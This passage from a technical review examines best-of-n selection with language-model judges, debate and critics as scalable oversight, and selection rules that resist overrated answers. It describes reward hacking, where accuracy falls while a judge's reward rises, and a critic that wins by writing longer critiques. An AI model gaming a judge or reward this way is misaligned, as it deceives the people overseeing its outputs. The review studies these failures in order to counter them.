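| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
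| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, though the first fell to 7.3 points under a simpler prompt. The previous section's drop of 7 to 10 points in wrong solutions accepted comes from those three pairings. On the puzzles, a solver's explanation alone helped the judge recognise correct solutions but also led it to approve more wrong ones. The critic gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which a program fails or a grid that breaks the proposed rule.

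Debate helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic classified solutions better than the judge did when the judge saw only the solution, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it. All the strong models were better at checking solutions than at writing them, including the two whose critics didn't help, so that gap alone doesn't reliably predict whether debate will help. Because both conditions were missing in the same two pairings and the sample is so small, the study can't show which condition matters more.

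Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the pairings where debate helped, removing the later rounds left the verdict unchanged in 94% to 99% of cases. Adding the method to best-of-n therefore takes fairly little compute, since each candidate needs only one critique. It also means the judge relies mostly on the critic's ability. In those pairings, judges that saw a critique ended up within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1, so the judge will mostly miss the mistakes that the critic misses.

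### Is it the reply or the second argument?

A debate gives the judge both a second argument and replies. Researchers separate their effects by using double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither advocate sees the other's case.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, made this comparison on the same kind of hidden stories that Khan and colleagues used. They made their advocates persuasive by training instead of by choosing among drafts. These are the judge's accuracies, with the consultancy figures averaged over the stages of training:

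| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| One argument for one answer | 68% |
| One argument for each answer, scored separately and then combined | 72% |
| Both arguments together, without replies | 75% |
| A debate with replies | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between the first row and the last came without any reply from an opponent. One-round debates, where neither debater can respond to the other, were also as easy to judge as two-round ones. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that either their debaters weren't refuting each other well or the judge wasn't using the refutations.

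This is encouraging for best-of-n, where candidates can't reply to one another but a judge can compare them side by side. The comparison helps only if at least one candidate makes a good case for the right answer, though, whereas a critic could object even if they all made the same mistake.

An opponent's reply can also make the judge less accurate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used hard multiple-choice questions on which two strong models, the experts, disagreed and one of them was right. Small judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, averaged 57.0% accuracy after double consultancy and 49.2% after a five-round debate. Debate gave higher accuracy in 4 of the 12 combinations of judge, question set and pair of experts. It did worst on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely difficult questions from many fields, where accuracy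 ranged from 33% to 44%. Picking between the two experts' answers at random would have averaged 50%, so on questions far beyond the judge's ability, five rounds of argument apparently favoured the wrong answer.

Jiang and colleagues propose a cooperative alternative. The two experts read each other's reasoning, list their conflicts, and may change their answers over up to five rounds before the judge decides. Accuracy averaged 62.1%, while always siding with the stronger expert would have given 64.6%. The judge contributed very little, because the experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases.

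They also tested best-of-n inside this cooperative protocol. In each round, one expert wrote one, two or four versions of its argument, and the other expert's model picked the most persuasive, under instructions not to check the facts. These are the final numbers of correct verdicts on 126 graduate-level science questions:

| Versions per argument | GPT-4o writes them | Claude Sonnet 4 writes them |
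| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 85 (67%) | 85 (67%) |
| 2 | 90 (71%) | 87 (69%) |
| 4 | 89 (71%) | 84 (67%) |

The best and worst results differ by five questions for GPT-4o and by three for Claude. With 126 questions and accuracy near 67%, the standard deviation from chance alone is about five questions, so the table shows no clear effect in either direction. Four versions are also too few to reveal an effect that appears only at large n. Nor is the table evidence about debate, because the experts were trying to agree and the selected arguments had to persuade the other expert, not the judge.

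### People and models as judges

All the judges so far were language models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people across five conditions and asked them about scientific and technical developments that few non-specialists know well. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s had limited an existing market for supersonic flight or merely explored the idea. They balanced each group so that about half its members began with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for assigned answers, with no selection among drafts.

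People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In the consultancy condition, a lone advocate made people more confident but no more accurate (51.3% before, 48.8% after), which is the loss of warning described under claim (c). Confidence was still informative after debate. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, 61% of people's judgments after the debate were right, compared with 74% of those made with confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

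The comparison between the two protocols is less reliable than the rise in accuracy within debate. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The final accuracies differ by nine points, which could easily be chance with roughly 100 people per condition.

Model judges, asked the same questions without any instructions about what to believe, gave mixed results:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
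| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. Most of the models had probably learned the facts already, so they had few errors to correct, and every model except Gemma still scored well above the people after the debate. The study is evidence that debate can correct people's mistakes, but it doesn't show that people judge debates better than models do. Gemma's result is more worrying, because Gemma began with mostly right answers and the debate led it to abandon many of them.

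Carro and colleagues also instructed the judge models to start with a true or false belief about each topic. When the belief was false, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 17% to 6%. These figures are hard to interpret because the prompt included instructions both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to abandon it for strong enough reasons. A judge that kept the false belief may simply have been following the first instruction.

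When the judges were models, panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. When all the judges on a panel were copies of one model and discussed the debate afterwards, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. The opposite happened on panels of different models.

### Training for persuasion instead of selecting for it

Training can push a model much further towards whatever convinces the judge than choosing among a few drafts can. It also changes what the model writes on every question, so results from training are only indirect evidence about best-of-n.

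Arnesen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to win debates, which raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training consultants to convince the same judge had no clear effect on accuracy, whereas Khan and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they selected consultants' drafts. The difference may come from the judges. As the previous section showed, accuracy has to fall when a judge agrees with almost every consultant. An untrained GPT-4-Turbo agreed with consultants 72% of the time even before the consultants were trained, so Arnesen and colleagues first trained the judge to be less agreeable. It then agreed with the fully trained consultants only about half the time.

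Debaters and consultants also learned different habits in training. Trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as before. Trained consultants seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speech repeated their first. A different model, GPT-4o, then judged the speeches. The debaters' win rates with GPT-4o and with the judge used in training had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. Much of what the consultants learned therefore worked mainly on the judge they had trained against. This is some evidence against claim (c) in its general form, at least for persuasion that a model learns by training without an opponent.

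In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) evolved the debaters' instructions without changing the models' weights. Over 20 generations, they kept the instructions that won the most debates and had a model write variations on them. For comparison, they evolved other instructions to maximise the judge's accuracy. On new questions, the instructions evolved for persuasion did at least as well as those evolved for accuracy. In one run, win ratings and accuracy correlated at 0.89, but that run used only ten questions. Best-of-n selects whatever works on one question, while this method selects a style of arguing that works across many, so an error peculiar to a single question is less likely to decide what is selected.

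Opposition can also fail because the critic learns to fool the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on competition-style mathematics, using a weaker model's approval as the reward. With no critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the reward kept rising. With a critic trained to argue against each solution, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near its peak. Training on the answer key gave 77.3%. In early trials, however, the critiques grew longer until the critic won almost every time, right or wrong, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words.

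They also describe a study by Gould and colleagues that is closer to ordinary selection because it used best-of-n as a stand-in for training. Adding a critic made judgments more accurate, but they improved little more when the critic's arguments were optimised as well.

### What a critic has to catch

These results are consistent once we consider which wrong answers the critic catches. Suppose a judge alone accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Suppose also that a critic objects to 10% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and the judge rejects everything the critic objects to. The last column assumes that half of all answers are right.

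| Case | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 90% | 40% | 69% |
| Critic's objections unrelated to the judge's verdicts | 81% | 20% | 80% |
| Critic catches only wrong answers the judge already rejects | 81% | 40% | 67% |

The critic is equally accurate in the last two rows. In the final row, it duplicates the judge's work and adds false alarms, so the judge would do better without it. A critic that is a copy of the base model may also share the misunderstandings that cause the base model's mistakes.

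A judge can recover some of the right answers lost to false alarms by testing the critic's objections, but only if they contain something it is able to check, such as a quotation, a failing input or a single line of arithmetic. This may be why debate helped most judges when the advocates could quote a hidden text, and why it did so badly with small judges on Humanity's Last Exam. The critic also needs either more pressure to be right than to win, or a limit such as the 150-word cap, because a critic that can talk the judge out of any answer will remove right answers as well as wrong ones.

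Best-of-n may make the critic's task harder as n grows, because the wrong answers that win from a large pool can be very different from the base model's usual mistakes. A critic could catch half of all wrong answers but very few of the winning ones. Testing this would require running best-of-n at the intended n without the critic, collecting the wrong answers that win, and counting how many the critic can get the judge to reject.

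## Can a different selection rule stop accuracy from falling?

Most proposed remedies keep the base model and the judge and change only the rule for choosing an answer from the scores. They differ in how they treat an answer with an undeserved high score. They are easy to compare on an earlier example, in which 40% of the base model's answers are correct and score 1, 59.9% are wrong and score 0, and 0.1% are wrong but score 2. The accuracy of ordinary best-of-n peaks at 98.6% when n = 12, then falls towards zero as n grows.

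### Drawing fewer samples

The remedy that takes the least compute is to stop at a small n. At n = 12, only about 1.2% of pools contain a 2, though the overrated answer still wins in those pools.

The best limit also varies between questions. Suppose that on another question, 5% of answers are wrong and score 2, instead of 0.1%. The best n is then 5, which gives an accuracy of 72%. Keeping the limit of 12 would lower accuracy to 54%.

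### Picking at random, with better odds for high scores

Soft best-of-n draws and scores n answers as usual, then picks one of them at random, with

P(answer i) proportional to e^(a × score of answer i)

At a = 0 every candidate has the same chance. As a grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n.

This rule weighs an overrated answer against all the correct ones together. With a = 3.2, an answer scored 1 is about 24 times as likely to be picked as one scored 0, and an answer scored 2 about 600 times as likely. A pool of 1,000 contains roughly one answer scored 2 and 400 correct answers, so the correct answers have most of the total weight and the rule picks one of them about 89% of the time. Ordinary best-of-n picks a correct answer 37% of the time at the same n. Adding more samples hardly changes the 89%, because the proportions in the pool stay the same.

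In this example, soft best-of-n with a large pool also reaches at most 89% accuracy. It picks too many 0s when a is too small (64% accuracy at a = 1) and too many 2s when a is too large (50% at a = 6). Ordinary best-of-n with n = 12 does better than either.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) tested soft best-of-n on prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. A 1-billion-parameter model wrote up to 256 replies to each prompt, and a language model's ratings of harmlessness served as the ground truth. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and soft best-of-n reduced this decline. The differences were only a few hundredths on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's theoretical bounds are better for ordinary best-of-n when the reward model makes no errors.

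### Tuning the rule against true scores

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose HedgeTune, a method for choosing n or a. It needs a set of answers with both the judge's scores and true scores. The true scores might come from a better judge that is too expensive to use every time. HedgeTune converts the judge's scores into ranks and looks for the setting at which average true quality stops rising. For soft best-of-n, this is where rank and true quality are no longer correlated among the answers that the rule selects. While the correlation is positive, favouring high ranks more strongly still raises average true quality.

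One test of this used an artificial judge that matched the truth except in its top 5% of answers, where higher scores meant lower quality. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with the best a gave true quality 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. Another test repeated the set-up of Gao and colleagues, with a larger reward model standing in for the truth. Whenever quality rose and then fell, tuning a found the peak. If higher scores always mean lower quality, the best setting is a = 0, which means no selection.

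HedgeTune relies on a theorem that average true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. The theorem is too broad as Khalaf and colleagues state it. For example, if a judge's reliability at rank u is u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, accuracy rises to 55% at n = 4, falls to 45% at n = 25 and rises again to 58% at n = 100. The theorem does hold if reliability changes direction at most once as u rises, which follows from the result of Gui and colleagues described earlier. Stopping at the first peak can therefore miss a better n, so it is safer to try several values across the whole range.

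The tuned setting is also an average over the calibration questions, so it can be wrong for an individual question, as the limit of 12 was above.

### The pessimistic algorithm

Huang and colleagues designed a rule with a guarantee that doesn't get worse as n grows. It has one main setting, β, and works like this:

1. Draw n answers from the base model and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the weights max(0, (score − λ)/β) average exactly 1.
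3. Draw n fresh answers and go through them in order. Accept each with probability weight/M, where M is the weight of the highest possible score, and return the first one accepted.
4. If none is accepted, return one more answer from the base model.

Steps 3 and 4 are called rejection sampling. An answer's weight is roughly the ratio of how often the rule returns it to how often the base model generates it.

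The four jacket candidates scored 0.35, 0.81, 0.52 and 0.88. With β = 0.2, the cutoff is 0.47 and the weights are 0, 1.7, 0.25 and 2.05. If the base model wrote only these four answers, equally often, the rule would return candidate 4, the polished wrong answer, 51% of the time and one of the two correct answers the other 49%. Best-of-n with many samples would return candidate 4 almost every time.

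The rule does much better when the overrated answer is rare. With β = 0.4 in the running example, the cutoff is just above 0, so answers that score 0 get no weight, and a 2 gets about twice the weight of a 1. Correct answers are 400 times as common as 2s, so accuracy is 99.5%. Soft best-of-n can't match this because its weights grow exponentially with the score, so to make 0s unlikely it has to give a 2 far more weight than a 1.

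The guarantee doesn't depend on n because the weights have a fixed upper limit. When scores run from 0 to R, the cutoff λ must be at least −β. If it were lower, every weight would exceed 1, but the weights must average 1. So no weight can exceed 1 + R/β, however many samples the program draws. In ordinary best-of-n, the maximum weight is n, so it rises with every sample. With this rule, extra samples only make the estimate of λ more accurate and make the program more likely to accept a sample.

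Leaving out constants, the guarantee is

regret ≤ √(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β

where C is the coverage coefficient and ε² the judge's mean squared error, as before. It applies once n is somewhat larger than R/β. The second term is the cost of selecting too timidly and the third the cost of trusting the judge too much. They balance at β = ε/√C. Accuracy can still slip as n grows if it starts out better than the guarantee, but it can't drop below it.

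Choosing β this way requires knowing C and ε, which nobody knows for a real question. In the running example, C = 2.5 and ε² = 0.004, so the formula gives β = 0.04 and accuracy is 97%. The exact value doesn't matter much here, since any β from 0.03 to 0.4 gives at least 96%. But β = 1 gives 64%, and at 0.001 or below the rule accepts only 2s.

Huang and colleagues compared the two rules with up to 8,192 samples. The next table gives the change in accuracy relative to a single answer from Phi-3-Mini, with the earlier figures for best-of-n in brackets.

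| Judge | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OASST | +0.9% (−5.6%) | −0.7% (−5.6%) | +3.4% (+3.3%) |
| Gemma-RM | +5.6% (+4.1%) | +14.3% (+7.6%) | +18.4% (+15.4%) |
| Llama-RM | +12.0% (+12.1%) | +24.5% (+25.4%) | +41.5% (+41.7%) |
| ArmoRM | +12.4% (+13.1%) | +21.1% (+16.2%) | +26.7% (+21.7%) |

The difference is clearest for OASST on GSM8K, where the pessimistic rule prevented the loss but was barely more accurate than a single answer. Many other differences are not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the pessimistic rule, because it used the best β while best-of-n used n = 8,192 instead of its best n. Yu and colleagues observe that the pessimistic rule does not easily beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n, and they consider it too conservative.

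### Marking down unfamiliar answers

Their alternative, called caution, adjusts each answer's score separately. A reward model turns an answer into a list of internal features before scoring it. Yu and colleagues train a small network to predict those features from ordinary answers that the base model wrote. The training needs questions but no labels. The network's predictions are close for answers like the ones it trained on and poor for unusual ones, so the program selects on

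adjusted score = reward model's score − w × prediction error

where w sets the strength of the penalty. An overrated answer loses its advantage if it is unfamiliar enough. In the running example, a 2 would have to lose more than one point relative to the correct answers.

The network was trained only on GSM8K questions and tested with OASST as the judge and n up to 512. Each table cell gives peak accuracy, followed by accuracy at n = 512.

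| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline in accuracy. The 15.5% improvement that Yu and colleagues highlight is relative, and it appears to compare caution's peak with plain best-of-n at n = 512. With n = 512 for both, caution is 9.6 percentage points more accurate. The difference between the two methods' peaks is 3.3 points, which is a fairer estimate of what caution adds for someone who already knows the best n.

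On the two harder sets, picking the most familiar answer worked better than combining familiarity with the reward model's score. Much of the benefit of caution on these sets came from reducing the influence of a reward model that was making selection worse.

The penalty requires a network that predicts the reward model's features well for typical answers but less well for unusual ones. Larger networks were more accurate overall, but using them led to slightly worse selections because they also predicted the features of unusual answers well. Replacing the reward model's features with those of a random network made the penalty much less effective, reducing accuracy at n = 512 from 81.0% to 74.9% at the same penalty strength.

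In one example from Yu and colleagues, a solution to a laundry problem halved the wrong person's amount and reached a wrong answer. The reward model ranked it first of 1,000, but the caution penalty moved it to 996th. They think this was probably because the solution didn't give its final answer in the required format. A solution with the same mistake in the right format might have kept the high rank.

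### Using agreement between samples

When solutions end in a number or a short phrase, a program can count how often each final answer appears. Majority voting returns the most common answer and ignores the judge. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) combines these counts with the judge's scores. Its rule groups solutions by final answer, drops any group below a chosen share of the samples, and returns the remaining answer with the highest average score.

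This removes a rare outlier completely. If the 2s in the running example make up 0.1% of a large pool and the threshold is 0.5%, the judge can't choose them. Accuracy approaches 100% if the correct solutions all give the same final answer. But the rule also drops a correct answer that the base model writes once in a thousand samples, and finding such answers is a main reason for drawing thousands. The recommended threshold is three quarters of the correct answer's share, which is unknown. The method also doesn't suit proofs or essays, which can't easily be grouped.

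Di and colleagues tested Best-of-Majority on problems from the AIME, a school mathematics competition, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a specialised mathematics reward model. As n rose from 100 to 2,000, best-of-n tended to get worse and majority voting stayed low. Best-of-Majority stayed fairly level and was ahead of both from n = 200.

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds five solutions step by step and takes a majority vote on the final answer. For each new step, the base model proposes a continuation, and two verifiers estimate the chance that the step is correct and the chance that the solution will end in the right answer. The program multiplies these estimates, raises the product to a power and accepts the step with that probability. After five rejections, it picks one of the rejected steps at random, favouring those with higher scores.

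Random acceptance limits the advantage of an overrated step. If the probability of acceptance is the combined score raised to the power of 10, the program accepts a step that scores 0.98 about 82% of the time and one that scores 0.95 about 60% of the time. It will often keep the lower-scoring step if that step is proposed first, whereas greedy search would always choose the higher-scoring one.

These are average accuracies over five sets of mathematics, science, common-sense and logic questions, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model:

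| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Single sample | 47.9% |
| Majority vote of 25 | 56.2% |
| Vote of 25, weighted by verifier score | 59.4% |
| Beam search on predicted success, then a vote | 60.7% |
| Verifier-guided self-consistency, power 10 | 63.1% |
| Verifier-guided self-consistency, power 1 | 59.5% |

The new method therefore beat the best alternative by 2.4 points, using the best of four powers and generating about 20% more text. On subjects outside the verifiers' training, beam search got worse as its budget grew, while the new method was more stable.

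### Keeping partial solutions that differ

Joo and Klabjan designed a rule for beams that fill up with versions of one overrated mistake. They call it maximin, because it maximises the total score after allowing for the worst errors the verifier might plausibly make. It assumes that similar partial solutions have similar errors. The program keeps the set with the largest value of

sum of scores − B × √(sum of similarities over all ordered pairs in the set, each solution paired with itself included)

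where similarity is 1 for identical solutions and close to 0 for unrelated ones, and B reflects how far the verifier might be wrong.

Suppose the program must keep two of three partial solutions. Two are nearly identical and score 0.95 and 0.94, while the third is different and scores 0.80. With B = 0.5, the near-identical pair has a value of 1.89 − 0.5 × √4 = 0.89. The solutions scoring 0.95 and 0.80 have a combined value of 1.75 − 0.5 × √2 = 1.04, so the program keeps that pair.

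Joo and Klabjan report that the rule, which needs no further training, improved ordinary verifier-guided search by 17% to 35% on average and beat the other methods in 14 of 16 settings. But when only one solution is kept, the penalty is the same for every candidate, so the rule doesn't change which one has the highest score. So even if the rule keeps a correct line of reasoning in the search, a wrong answer with a higher score can still be chosen at the end.

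### A misconception that the judge shares

All these remedies work best on mistakes that are rare, unfamiliar or unlike the other candidates, and a common misconception can be none of these. Suppose 50% of the base model's answers to the jacket question are £80, with a fluent explanation that equal changes cancel. Another 35% are £75, and 15% are assorted wrong answers. The judge's scores partly reflect the same misconception, at 0.9 for £80, 0.8 for £75 and 0.3 for the rest.

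The next table compares this case with the rare outlier from the running example. It shows the soft and pessimistic rules at their best settings, with a very large pool.

| Rule | Rare outlier | Shared misconception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-n, very large n | 0% | 0% |
| Best-of-n, best n | 98.6% (n = 12) | 35% (n = 1) |
| Soft best-of-n | 89% | 35% |
| Pessimistic algorithm | 99.5% | 37% |
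| Best-of-Majority | nearly 100% | 0% |

Limiting n, softening the choice and capping the weights stop selection from lowering accuracy much, but none of them is noticeably more accurate than taking a single answer. Best-of-Majority keeps both £75 and £80, since both are common, and then the judge picks £80. Majority voting picks £80 without using the judge. Caution would not mark £80 down, because half of the ordinary answers that its network trained on would contain the same explanation. In a step-by-step search, the maximin rule may keep a £75 solution, but the final choice is still £80.

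Better tuning can't solve this. A second question could have the same mix of answers, the same scores and the same familiarity, but with the 50% group being right. A rule that uses only this information has to treat the two questions alike, so favouring the less common answer loses as much accuracy on the second question as it gains on the first.

Di and colleagues prove that majority voting, with or without weighting votes by score, can keep failing as n grows if several wrong answers are each more common than the right one. This can happen even with a perfect reward model. Best-of-Majority would succeed in that case because a perfect reward model would choose correctly among the common answers. Agreement among samples therefore helps only if the reward model doesn't also favour the wrong answers.

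The experiments on these rules mostly report overall accuracy, which doesn't separate shared mistakes from isolated ones. Fadeeva and colleagues added random noise to the verifier scores, and their method still performed comparatively well, but random noise is easier to handle than systematic error. They warn that when a verifier is confident about an incorrect step, their method may amplify the error.

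Studies of judges provide more direct evidence. Iyengar found that at least six of eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers to competition problems, which suggests that shared mistakes are common. The study by He and colleagues, which planted misunderstandings, is even more direct evidence. In that study, correcting the test-writer's prompt helped more than adding tests.

The remedy for a shared misconception is therefore a check whose result doesn't depend on it. For the jacket, a calculator that multiplies 100 by 0.75 is enough. For code, the check might be a test written by someone who read the original requirements, and for a factual claim, it might be a comparison with the source. A critic can also help if it points to something the judge can check. Such checks can take a lot of work, so a program could reserve them for questions where two different answers are both common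 and both score highly, as £75 and £80 do here. That would miss a misconception so common that the base model almost never writes anything else.
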